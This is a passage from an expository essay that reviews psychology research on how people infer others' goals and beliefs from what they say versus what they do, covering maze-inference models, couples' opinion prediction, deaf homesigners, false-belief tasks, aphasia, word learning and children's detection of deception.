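P(words | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would say those words. To estimate it, the model finds the most efficient plan for reaching each gem and picks out the steps the robot would have to perform, such as unlocking a door. It assumes a 95% chance that the person will speak if the plan requires the robot's help, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. GPT-3, an early large language model, then estimates the probability that someone asking for those steps would use that particular sentence. P(actions | goal) is calculated as before.

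The following example uses invented numbers. The person asks for the blue door and later takes a step towards the blue gem.

| Gem | Before | Chance of this request | After the request | Chance of this step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

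The request fits the blue and yellow gems equally well, and the step is equally likely whether the goal is the yellow, red or green gem. Without the request, the same step would have raised the probability of the blue gem only to 0.50. The order of the request and the step makes no difference, because the observer multiplies their probabilities.

The participants' judgements correlated closely with the model's, at 0.965 when participants knew what the person had said and 0.925 when they did not. Ying and colleagues also compared people who had seen the request with a version of the model that ignored it, and the correlation fell to 0.87.

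At the start, participants who saw the request gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who didn't. Halfway through, the figures were 0.56 and 0.44, and at the end they were 0.94 and 0.92. The request also made participants agree more with one another. The standard deviation of their judgements was 0.150 with the request, about a fifth lower than the 0.188 without it.

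Participants made their first judgement before anyone had moved, so those who had not seen the request were guessing among four gems. The gap at the start therefore measures the value of a request compared with no evidence. A better comparison of words with behaviour is between the 0.51 that people reached from the request alone and the 0.92 that they eventually reached from the actions alone. In these mazes, people who saw the request identified the goal sooner, but people who only watched identified it too. The extra agreement may largely reflect this head start, since people who saw only the actions remained unsure for longer.

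People did so well from actions alone partly because they had only a few possible goals to choose from, as in the experiments with apes and infants. A remark can also suggest a goal that an observer would never have thought of, such as going to apologise to a neighbour, and this experiment could not measure that.

The agents were also nearly rational. Ying and colleagues noticed that the model's inferences could go wrong if the person stood still for a few extra moves. They acknowledge that real speakers forget to mention things, or ask for help with a plan that isn't the best one. The model's inferences also depend on the speaker being honest. If the person had asked for the blue door to mislead a rival, P(words | goal) would have raised the probability of the wrong gems.

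However, the experiment may understate what words can do, because the person asked only for help along the way. Saying "I want the blue gem" would presumably have brought the first judgement close to 1.

### Ten years together, five minutes of questions

An observer can wait for a person to pick up a gem, but an opinion may never lead to an observable action. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) compared ways of finding out what someone else thinks, and in the last of its 25 experiments one of these was to ask them.

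The 104 couples in the study had been together for ten years on average. One partner rated 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale, and the other had to predict the ratings. Some predictors could use any strategy except asking their partner. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. The rest had five minutes to ask their partner about all or half of the statements. They heard the answers in ordinary conversation, so they still had to translate them into numbers.

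| What the predictor did first | Correlation with partner's ratings | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 0.65 to 0.66 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Imagining the partner's point of view did not make predictions more accurate. The correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.39, which could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but the average distance between the predictions and the ratings also grew (p = 0.031). Across all 25 experiments, people who tried to take someone else's perspective were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. About 68% of the 336 people the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected taking the other person's perspective to help.

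Predictors who asked about half the statements did better only on that half. Eyal and colleagues used statements that had little to do with one another, and they point out that the result would be different for related ones. The more of someone's behaviour a statement bears on, the more it helps others predict. If Alice tells a friend that she objects to killing animals, he can predict what she will order in restaurants neither of them has visited, which he couldn't do if she had said only that she likes the soup at the vegetarian café.

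The predictors had little idea how much asking had helped. Their confidence ratings were about the same whatever they had done, and the number of statements they thought they had right was only weakly related to the actual number (r = 0.15, which could easily be chance). If people don't notice when they have been told something useful, their impressions of how they understand others are poor evidence of how they actually do it. Hutto's truism may be right, but people would not reliably learn it from everyday experience.

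The experiment favours asking in two ways. It measured accuracy against *self-reports*, people's statements about their own goals, preferences or reasons. If a man wrongly believes he enjoys parties, he will tell his wife so and give the same answer on the questionnaire, and her prediction will count as correct. The conversation may also have changed some opinions. Couples who had discussed every statement held more similar views afterwards than couples who discussed none (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.31).

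The experiment also does not compare words with behaviour. After ten years together, the predictors who asked nothing had seen much of what their partners did and heard much of what they said, so the 0.50 reflects both.

### Words, voice and face

Other psychologists have tried to separate the effects of words and visible behaviour by removing the sound or the picture from recordings. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, used a recording of people who had reported what they were thinking and feeling at the time. Participants guessed these thoughts and feelings from the full video, the sound alone, a written transcript or the silent video. The words contributed most to their accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues, which still helped a little.

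Participants seemed to pay more attention to the words when Hall and Schmid Mast asked about thoughts, and more to what they could see when the question was about feelings. A plan or a reason is more like a thought than a feeling, so words probably matter more for goals than an average over both kinds of question would suggest.

Later studies also found that hearing matters more than seeing. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, filmed people describing emotional events in their lives and had others judge how they felt. Sound was critical to accurate judgements, especially the words. *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* reports five experiments with 1,772 people, in which those who only heard a speaker judged the speaker's emotions more accurately than those who only saw the speaker or those who did both. The proposed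 explanation is that people who can't see the speaker concentrate on the words and the tone of voice.

These results are weaker evidence about goals than they may seem. The people in Zaki and colleagues' films were telling stories, so almost everything of interest was in the words, and the silent versions showed very little action. If someone were mending a bicycle, a silent film would show their goal better than a sound recording would. As in the experiment with couples, accuracy also meant agreement with what people said about themselves. The studies support the modest claim that you learn more from listening to people than from watching them when they are talking about themselves.

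### How often do people ask?

*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three studies from Tilburg University that tested whether people ask whenever they can, as might be expected if asking works so well. Participants could ask but did not have to.

In the first, 46 people guessed how happy a partner would be with various ways of dividing money between them. They could message the partner in a chat window throughout, but only 12 asked anything relevant. Those 12 were no more accurate than the others, perhaps because most people feel much the same about money, so participants could rely on their own reactions.

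In the second, people guessed what price a partner would put on each of ten products. They could ask what the partner thought of a product, but not what price the partner would put on it. Of the 66 people who were free to ask, 15 asked about all ten products, while 25 asked about one or none. The more products people asked about, the closer their guesses were, though the correlation was fairly weak (a rank correlation of 0.28).

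The third study was the most natural. Pairs of friends had five minutes alone in a video call before one of them predicted the other's views on 21 statements. Of the 80 predictors who could ask but did not have to, 24 asked nothing and only ten asked about everything. On average they asked about 8.75 statements. Here the link between asking and accuracy was strong, at 0.70. The more confident predictors were at the start, the fewer questions they asked, although their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

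The researchers had told half of these pairs that asking was the best strategy. Those pairs discussed 10.3 statements on average, compared with 7.2 for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The recordings suggest why some people held back. One thought it would be "a little bit stupid" to go through all the questions. Another read a statement aloud, ignored the friend's offer to give an opinion, and announced what the friend would think.

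That last predictor and others may have felt that asking would spoil the game, since showing how well they knew their friends was a kind of reward. People may ask more when a mistake would matter, but even then they don't always ask. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* cites research in which doctors interrupted their patients after 23 seconds on average, before some of them had explained what was wrong. It also notes that people following spoken directions through a maze do ask for clarification, but less than one might expect.

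### Do people learn goals largely from what others say?

How much words help depends on the kind of goal. Adults are very good at inferring simple goals that somebody is about to reach, such as a gem in a maze, without words, and so are apes and infants within narrower limits. Words have a large advantage for opinions, and probably for reasons and long-term plans too. The couples learned more about each other's opinions from five minutes of questions than they could work out from ten years of living together.

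None of this research shows how people learn one another's goals in everyday life. A study of that would need to record how often people hear about a goal, how often they see it pursued and which of the two they rely on. The Tilburg studies suggest that people rarely ask, but people also explain themselves without being asked, as Alice did over lunch, and they often talk about each other. An observer could therefore still learn a great deal from what people say.

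People can also agree about someone's goal without being told it or watching carefully. Many of the friends in the video calls seem to have started from their own opinions, and the predictions of the partners who asked nothing had a correlation of 0.35 with the predictors' own views. Assuming that other people want what you want is a normative assumption like any other. Two observers with similar tastes who both made it would agree about what Alice wanted, even if she had told them nothing and they had barely watched her. The claim that people seldom work out goals from behaviour alone could therefore be true even if they are told about them less often than Hutto supposes.

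## Which comes first, understanding speech or reading goals from behaviour?

Two claims in psychology together suggest that understanding speech and reading goals from behaviour each depend on the other. One is that children learn to read minds largely through conversation, so someone who had never had a conversation would be poor at working out what others think. The other is that children have to read goals before they can learn words, because they need to know what a speaker is talking about. Yet comparing what people learn from words with what they learn from watching assumes that they could do either without the other.

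If children learn how to interpret actions from conversation, two adults who silently watch a stranger and infer the same goal may do so because of things people told them decades earlier.

### Adults who have never shared a language

Almost everyone grows up with conversation. *Homesigners* come closest to growing up without it. They are deaf people whose hearing families do not sign and who have never joined a signing community. They invent gestures to communicate with their relatives, who never fully learn the system. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, who had spent half a year at school on average.

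The study compared them with two other groups. One was six deaf adults who had been among the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language at a school in Managua, beginning in the late 1970s. These adults had a language community and about ten years of schooling. The other was eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling.

Three of the tasks concerned pictures and points of view. In the first, the experimenter put two pictures back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and asked what the participant and the experimenter could each see. Everyone got this right. In the second, participants looked at a mug or a toy truck on a turntable and picked the photograph that matched the experimenter's view. The groups did about equally well (p = 0.80), although one homesigner and one Spanish speaker tended to pick the view from their own side. In the third, the experimenter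 photographed a toy duck on a chair and swapped the duck for a truck while the print developed face down. Everyone who took this test knew the photograph would show the duck.

A *false-belief task* tests whether someone can predict an action based on another person's mistaken belief. Most versions tell a story and then ask a question about it, which would be unfair to people without a shared language. Gagne and Coppola used a version in which participants were first tricked themselves. They were offered plates with one, two and four cookies and chose the four, which turned out to be ceramic. When asked what a matchbox went with, they chose something to light, such as a candle, and then found a key in the box instead of matches. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and participants earned a small sum each time they correctly predicted what the newcomer would pick.

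| Group | Predicted the choice of fake cookies | Predicted the matchbox mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Early signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The people who failed all predicted what someone who knew the truth would do, which was to choose the two real cookies and to match the matchbox with a lock, so they were not guessing. They also remembered the tricks, because anyone who had forgotten them would have gone by appearances and given the right answer. Once the newcomer had discovered each trick, everyone predicted the next choice correctly.

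Even so, this is weak evidence that language caused the difference. The homesigners lacked both a shared language and schooling, so the fairest comparison is with the unschooled Spanish speakers. If language had no effect, there would still be about a one in seven chance that all four people in these two groups who passed the cookie test were Spanish speakers. For the matchbox, the equivalent chance is about one in four.

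The Spanish speakers' results are also odd, because half of these adults, most of them farm workers, failed the easier of two tests of a kind that many five-year-olds pass. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, calls this a control-group failure that would invalidate the experiment, and points out that most five-year-olds haven't been to school either. Gagne and Coppola suggest that these adults seldom deal with strangers and so get little practice, and note that children in societies without writing don't always pass such tests. Perhaps school teaches people to handle unusual games with laminated pictures. If so, the test measures something besides mind reading, and the homesigners would have been at the same disadvantage.

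Gagne and Coppola mention another problem with the test, that the experimenters could hear. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they had no visible way of learning, such as that someone is running down the hall. A homesigner might therefore expect a hearing newcomer to know about the key, and would fail the test for a sensible reason.

A larger study has not made the answer much clearer. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, gave similar tests to 35 deaf people in Peru, aged 6 to 22, with up to 16 years of language experience. Nearly all passed the photograph test, but only 7 passed the cookie test and 11 the matchbox test. Older participants with more years of language were more likely to pass the cookie test. Language experience did not predict success on the matchbox test,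 which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

### What the homesigners could do

Participants in the Nicaraguan study also had to predict which sticker the newcomer would choose. The answer was sometimes obvious, as when one sticker was clean and the others crumpled, and sometimes a matter of taste, as with smiley faces in two colours. Gagne and Coppola conclude from these trials that homesigners understand desires and have trouble only with false beliefs.

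The trials are weak evidence, because they were meant to teach the rules of the game and Gagne and Coppola give no scores for them. A participant could solve the obvious ones by asking "Which would I take?" and might predict a colour other than their own favourite just by guessing.

Everyday behaviour is better evidence. Begby describes how homesigners make sure that someone is looking before they gesture, and repeat or change a gesture that wasn't understood. Gagne and Coppola themselves report that homesigners have fairly typical social lives. Begby argues that nobody could manage this with a serious deficit in understanding minds, so the false-belief results must be misleading. He may be right about the deficit, but a person could be good at repairing conversations and still fail to foresee someone's mistake, because a puzzled listener usually looks puzzled and someone who is confidently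 wrong does not.

### Deaf children with and without signing parents

Deaf children provide a larger and better natural experiment. More than 90% have hearing parents, few of whom sign fluently, while deaf children of signing parents have conversations from infancy. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews several comparisons of these two groups. In one, deaf children of about nine who had learned to sign late passed 1.44 of three false-belief tasks on average, while children with a signer at home passed 2.73. Hearing children half their age passed 2.52. Teachers rated the two deaf groups about equally good at language by then, which suggests that the late signers did worse because they had missed conversation when they were younger.

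Conversation may continue to matter after infancy. In Estonia, native signers at schools that used both sign and speech scored 6.59 out of 8 on a set of mind-reading tests, about the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught through speech alone scored 4.46. But the children were not randomly assigned to schools, so the two groups of signers may have differed in other ways.

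Late signers might simply misunderstand the questions. To avoid this problem, Meristo and colleagues showed toddlers aged nearly two a silent film in which a cat looked for a mouse that had moved while the cat was away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first towards the place where the cat had last seen the mouse. None of the ten deaf toddlers with hearing parents did, although the two groups performed equally well when the cat had seen the mouse move. The groups were very small, however, and other laboratories have had trouble replicating eye-movement studies of this kind.

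The disadvantage is mostly a delay. Peterson and Siegal's *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* summarises 11 studies in which deaf children from hearing families lagged behind. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues found that many more passed theory-of-mind tests at 13 to 16 than at younger ages. Some of these children understand more than the tests suggest. Meristo and Surian describe 5- to 12-year-olds who failed to predict what a mistaken person would do but could explain the action well once they had seen it.

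The cause of a child's deafness may also matter. Blind children have trouble inferring what others think or want if their blindness comes from damage to the nervous system, but not if only the eyeball is damaged. Meristo and Surian note that nobody has checked for a similar pattern among deaf children. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, while illness is a more common cause among deaf children of hearing parents, so the two groups may differ in more than their exposure to conversation.

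### Learning the signs for "know" and "think"

In Nicaragua, researchers could watch adults acquire new ways to talk about minds. The first children at the Managua school created a language with few signs for mental states, and later pupils added more. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested both generations over two years. Scientific American describes the task: a boy leaves the room, and his playmate moves a toy they had stored under a bed. Participants choose a picture of where the boy looks when he returns.

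Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and tended to fail the task. Those whose language developed during the two years also improved at it. Westra, in *Talking about Minds*, attributes the change to contact with younger signers, and notes that brain maturation can't explain it because these people were already adults.

Changes that happen together don't show which caused which, and people who spent more time with younger signers may have gained more than vocabulary. One result in Gagne and Coppola's study also points the other way. Five of the six early signers had taken the same cookie and matchbox tests about ten years before, and they had not improved. Another Nicaraguan study found that 10 of 11 people who had learned to sign before age 10 passed a false-belief task, compared with 4 of 11 who had learned after 12. As Begby notes, those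 who passed did not refer to beliefs and wishes more often than those who failed. The studies indicate that language helps, but their results conflict on which part of it does.

Research on hearing children has not settled this either. Westra reports that a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan, Astington and Dack could not single out any one aspect of language. Language ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in mind-reading scores, after adjusting for age. Early language ability also predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language, which favours the first claim. Nearly all hearing children hear plenty of talk, so we can infer little from the 10% figure about what would happen to a child who heard none.

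### Can people be taught to read minds?

Training studies come closer to showing cause and effect. In one described by Meristo and Surian, some of the 43 deaf children of hearing parents took a six-week course that used drawings of thought bubbles. The trained children's average rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of three false-belief tasks, while the others hardly improved. In another study, deaf college students spent four sessions discussing what characters in stories were thinking. They improved on new stories and more often explained silent films of moving shapes in terms of mental states. Students who had discussed physical events did not.

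Some programmes teach grammar instead. A *complement clause* is the second part of a sentence such as "She thinks that it is a shoe". The whole sentence can be true even if the thing is a sponge, which makes these clauses convenient for talking about mistakes. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) cites findings that deaf children who understand complement clauses do better on false-belief tasks, even those that use hardly any words. After 15 to 18 weeks of practice with the clauses, 8 of 12 deaf children passed a test that all had failed at the start, though some might have improved without it.

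Lohmann and Tomasello's 2003 study of hearing three-year-olds helps to separate the effect of talk from that of experience. They showed the children deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. Talking about the deception helped children pass false-belief tests, and so did practice with complement clauses, but seeing the objects without such talk did not.

All this talk may teach children only to recognise questions about beliefs. Westra argues that they can represent beliefs early on but don't expect people to ask about them. When an experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?", a three-year-old may think the question is where Sally has to look to find it. Three-year-olds tended to pass when experimenters asked where she would look *first*. Meristo and Surian point out that this account doesn't explain the results from the deaf toddlers who watched the silent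 film, though there were only ten of them.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith made the strongest version of the first claim in 2014, comparing mind reading with reading print. In their view, infants start out with ways of forming accurate expectations about behaviour, but explicit thinking about other minds is a skill that each generation teaches the next through language. The training studies fit this view, and so does a difference between American and Chinese children described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. American children usually understand that people can hold different beliefs before they understand that someone can be ignorant of a fact. In China the order is reversed. Chinese parents also talk to their children more about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking.

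But children learn a good deal from talk that isn't meant to teach them. Children everywhere come to pass false-belief tests, mostly before they start school, though few of their parents set out to teach them about beliefs. The evidence that conversation helps is much stronger than the evidence that they need to be taught.

### Adults who have lost their grammar

If mind reading depends on language, people who lose their language should also lose the ability to read minds. Varley, Siegal and colleagues tested this with two patients who had *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by a stroke or other brain damage. Both had severely impaired grammar but could still reason about false beliefs. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (2006) reports a third patient, PH, who had trouble even with complement clauses. PH was almost perfect on false-belief tasks, including a wordless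 one about what one person thinks another person thinks.

These patients show that an adult can reason about false beliefs without being able to put them into sentences. But they had used language normally for most of their lives, so they are not evidence against the idea that conversation builds this ability. Siegal et al. (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, add that good grammar is not enough for such reasoning, since deaf children can have it and still fail false-belief tests.

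But the patients had not lost all their language. PH could still judge the degree of certainty that words about mental states imply. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* argues that people who have mainly lost grammar may keep some inner speech, and that a fairer test would involve people who can no longer match single words to pictures. Such patients are rare and do worse on reasoning tasks.

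Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, found a different pattern in 14 people with a disease that gradually destroys grammar. The patients watched silent films and judged whether the ending made sense. When the answer depended on a character's false belief, they were right 54% of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 88% for healthy people. When it depended only on physical causes, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for healthy people.

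Patients who were worse at repeating complement clauses also did worse on the false-belief films. But a working memory test predicted their film scores about as well, and the disease affects both grammar and working memory. Tracking what someone else believes takes memory and attention, so the patients' trouble with the films may not come from their loss of grammar. PH's nearly perfect scores are hard to explain if adults need grammar for the task, and one clear exception is stronger evidence here than an average over patients with several impairments.

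### Finding out what a new word means

Evidence for the second claim comes from how children learn words. When an adult says a new word, the child may be looking at one thing while the adult is talking about another. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin gave infants a toy and waited until they were absorbed in it. An adult then looked at a different toy inside a bucket and named it. An infant who linked each new word with whatever it was looking at would have chosen the wrong toy. When they later heard the word, infants of about 18 months usually chose the toy the adult had looked at.

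In a 1996 study by Baldwin and colleagues, infants heard a new word while examining a new toy. The speaker was either looking at the toy with them or sitting out of sight behind a screen. Infants of 18 to 20 months learned the word only from the speaker they could see, even though the word and the toy occurred together just as closely in both cases.

Children can follow someone's gaze without reading that person's goal. Tomasello and Barton's 1994 experiments tested something closer to goal reading. An adult told two-year-olds that she was going to find "the toma", a made-up word, and began taking unfamiliar objects from hiding places. She frowned at some and put them back, then smiled at one and stopped searching. The children learned that this last object was the toma, even though it wasn't the first one they saw after hearing the word. Tomasello and colleagues later got the same result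 with 18-month-olds.

Akhtar and Tomasello tested a version in which children could not simply link the word with the object that came with a smile, as the earlier children may have done. Two-year-olds had already seen which object was in a toy barn. The adult used a new word for the object when she said she would fetch it, but she could not open the barn. The children learned the word without seeing the object again, so they must have used their knowledge of what she was trying to get.

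Children can learn verbs this way too. When an adult announced an action with a made-up verb, then did one action accidentally ("Woops!") and another deliberately ("There!"), two-year-olds took the verb to mean the deliberate one. Younger infants already prefer to copy deliberate actions, and by two, children can apparently use the same distinction to learn a word.

### Learning words by counting

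Other psychologists think that children can learn words without considering what anyone wants. A child who hears "ball" in many situations could notice that a ball is the one thing usually present. Smith and Yu (2008) tested this with infants of 12 and 14 months. In each of 30 short trials, the infants saw two objects and heard two made-up words, with no sign of which word went with which object. A word's object appeared every time the word was heard, and the infants afterwards looked longer at the object that matched the word they were hearing. They had no speaker to watch, so they could not have used a speaker's goals.

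Ordinary infants also know a few words by 6 to 9 months. Bergelson and Swingley found in 2012 that infants of this age look towards the right picture when a parent names a common food or body part. Baldwin's infants could not reliably learn a word from a speaker who was looking at something else until they were about a year older.

A computer model suggests how much a child could learn by counting which words and sights occur together. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech, recorded by a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned only which words and images tended to go together, and it had no representation of anyone's goals. It matched a word to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But parents often name what their child is already looking at, so the recordings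 may have been easy to learn from partly because the adults had noticed what the child was attending to.

The two sides have also disagreed about particular experiments. In one by Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello, two-year-olds played with three toys alongside an adult and with a fourth while she was away. When she came back and exclaimed over a "gazzer", the children thought she meant the fourth toy, as if they knew it was new to her. Samuelson and Smith (1998) got the same result with the adult present throughout, by having the children play with the fourth toy at a different table with a glittery cloth, so the children may only have remembered that toy better. Diesendruck and colleagues replied in 2004 that children might take a deliberate move to another table as a hint, and found that children no longer favoured the toy when it ended up there by accident.

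The strict form of the second claim, that nobody can learn a word without reading a speaker's goal, is therefore probably false. Begby notes that some autistic people understand literal meaning almost as well as anyone, despite having trouble with what speakers are trying to get across. A weaker form, that reading goals helps children learn words, is well supported. Toddlers can learn a word by watching a speaker search for an object once, or try to get it from a locked barn, when counting how often the word and an object occur together would have given them the wrong answer or none.

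### Wants first, beliefs later

The two claims involve different kinds of mind reading, so they don't form a circle. Toddlers who learn the word "toma" have to see that an adult is looking for something, which is a kind of goal that apes and preverbal infants can recognise. The evidence from deaf people is mostly about false beliefs. A child could learn its first words by recognising simple goals, then use words to learn about beliefs. The order in which children pass tests fits this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children understand that people can want different things before they understand that people can be mistaken, and deaf children follow the same order, often years later.

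Children may take longer to understand beliefs than desires partly because of how people ordinarily talk. Westra observes that if Sally opens the cookie jar, we say she wanted a cookie, and it would be strange to add that she believed there were cookies in it. People seldom mention a belief unless it is wrong or in doubt. Children can also see what someone is reaching for, but a parent who says "think" has nothing to point at.

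Neither body of research provides much evidence about long-term plans or reasons. False-belief tasks usually test beliefs about where an object is or what is in a box, and someone could pass them all without being able to guess why Alice prefers vegetarian food. But what an observer thinks Alice believes affects what they conclude she wants. Two people who forget that Alice may never have heard of the nearer donut shop would agree that she prefers the farther one, and both could be wrong.

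## How do observers decide when words and actions conflict?

When Alice told her friend that she had been going to the café but gave in, her words helped to explain her walk. But people's words and actions sometimes suggest different goals. If Alice says she wants to save money and then spends freely all weekend, an observer has to decide whether to believe her words or her actions, or find a way to reconcile the two.

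In 1982 the psychologists Teresa Amabile and Loren Kabat showed people videotapes of a woman who described herself as introverted or extraverted and then behaved in one way or the other. When the two conflicted, her behaviour influenced people's impressions more than her self-description did. The experiment is better evidence about how people judge traits than about how they judge goals, because being extraverted consists largely of behaving that way, whereas people often want to save money and fail to do it.

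### A saver who spends

The rule that Ying and colleagues used for requests in a maze also applies when words and actions conflict:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal)

Suppose half of all people want to save. Of these, 90% would say so, but so would half of the others, perhaps because it sounds responsible. On a given weekend, 20% of the people who want to save spend freely, compared with 70% of those who don't. Alice says she wants to save and then spends freely.

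- She wants to save: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.090
- She does not: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175

The probability that she wants to save is therefore 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.175), or 0.34. Her words alone would have raised it from 0.50 to 0.64, and her spending alone would have lowered it to 0.22. The spending counts for more because it is 3.5 times as likely from someone who doesn't want to save, while the statement is only 1.8 times as likely from someone who does.

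Other assumptions give other answers:

| What the observer assumes | Others who would say they want to save | Savers who would spend freely | Probability that Alice wants to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| People are less honest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| People have less self-control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

Three observers could hear the same sentence and watch the same weekend but still disagree, because they assume different things about honesty and self-control. They could not easily settle the matter by studying more people, because they would need to know who really wants to save before they could measure how often people falsely claim to. With the original figures for spending, Alice's words would outweigh her actions if fewer than about 26% of the people who don't want to save claimed that they do.

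The calculation also assumes that savers who talk about saving spend no more than savers who keep quiet. This may be wrong, because people who save easily have little reason to mention it, while people who keep overspending may well announce that they want to stop. If half of the savers who talk about saving would spend freely, the answer is again 0.56.

The effect of a second weekend of spending depends on whether people's behaviour varies from weekend to weekend. If each weekend is an independent test, the probability that Alice wants to save falls from 0.34 to 0.13. But suppose that a fifth of savers, who have no self-control, and 70% of other people spend freely every weekend, and that everyone else never does. After the first weekend, the observer already knows that Alice always spends freely, so the probability stays at 0.34 after the second.

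### Lies, lapses and broken boilers

An observer can explain the mismatch between Alice's words and her spending in several ways.

| Explanation | What Alice wants | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | She never wanted to save | She gains by being believed |
| Change of mind | She wanted to save when she said so, but no longer does | She saved for a while and has stopped talking about it |
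| Weak will | She wants to save but gives in | She regrets spending and starts leaving her bank card at home |
| Mistake | She wants to save but has misjudged what she can afford | She stops spending when she sees her balance |
| Obstacle | She wants to save but can't | The money went on a broken boiler, and she saves again once it works |

A person's spending may conflict with what she says she wants. If she is lying, her words are no guide to what she wants. If she is weak-willed, acting on a mistaken belief or facing an obstacle, her words are a better guide than her spending, and an observer who assumes that actions speak louder than words will misread her. She may also be sincere but wrong about what she wants.

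Some evidence fits more than one explanation. If a woman says she wants to stop shopping but keeps doing it, she might hide her purchases because she is lying or because she is ashamed. Leaving her card at home when nobody will know is better evidence that she means what she says, because a liar would have no reason to do it.

Observers also consider whether the words or the actions came first. The review *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2005 experiment by Barden and colleagues. Participants read about a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio but failed to practise it, either before or after the broadcast. They thought the student less hypocritical if the failure came first, apparently because they inferred a change of heart.

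Sometimes observers disagree about what the words meant. In another study that Effron and colleagues describe, a manager publicly asks an employee to deliver some data by a certain date. The employee is reluctant, looks around at the others present and agrees, but then doesn't deliver. American participants lowered their opinion of how well his words matched his deeds more than Indian or Taiwanese participants did. The Indian and Taiwanese participants may have taken his reluctance as his real answer, in which case he had hardly broken his word. Or Americans may be more willing to treat one broken promise as a sign of character.

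### When children begin to doubt what people say

Very young children tend to trust words over actions. Freire, Eskritt and Lee (2004), in *Are Eyes Windows to a Deceiver’s Soul?*, showed 79 children a video of "Tricky Michelle", who hid a ball in one of three coloured cups. The children had heard repeatedly that she would try to trick them. She said that the ball might be in one cup, then glanced for two seconds at another, where it really was. Each child had six turns and found out after each one where the ball had been. On average, they chose as follows:

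| Age | Cup she named | Cup she looked at | Third cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

A child who guessed would choose each cup twice on average. The three-year-olds favoured the cup Michelle named, although they had heard that she was tricky and kept seeing that her clue was wrong. They did not reliably improve over the six turns.

Three-year-olds can follow a glance when they think someone is helping them. In an earlier experiment with 97 children, an actor claimed not to know where a toy was but glanced at the cup hiding it. Only 3 of the 32 three-year-olds found the toy on all three turns, compared with 34 of the 65 older children. When the experimenter said that the actor now wanted them to find it, 15 of the three-year-olds succeeded every time, though the actor also said "he's there" as she looked. When she covered the cup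 with her hand, 22 succeeded every time, even though they knew she was trying to trick them. Freire and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds recognise covering something as a way of hiding it, but don't realise that a deceiver can reveal where something is by looking at it.

This fits older evidence that young children rely heavily on what people say. In 1972 Solomon and Ali played recordings of a teacher whose tone did not always match her words. Kindergarten children judged her meaning mostly by the words, while older participants gave more weight to her tone. Infants in the experiment with "There!" and "Woops!" may have used tone to tell the two apart, but the tone in that experiment matched the words.

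Children also learn a less reliable idea about eyes. *Tell-Tale Eyes* (2008) reports that 6-year-olds can treat a speaker's looking away as a sign of lying, and that boys did so more when the experimenters removed the speakers' answers. Adults overwhelmingly share this belief, but *Windows to the Soul?* (Mann, Vrij and colleagues, 2012) reports that meta-analyses have found no significant link between gaze and deception. Two observers who see Alice look away as she talks about saving could therefore agree that she is lying and both be wrong. Michelle's glance was better evidence because she looked at the hiding place, which she could not have done reliably without knowing where it was.

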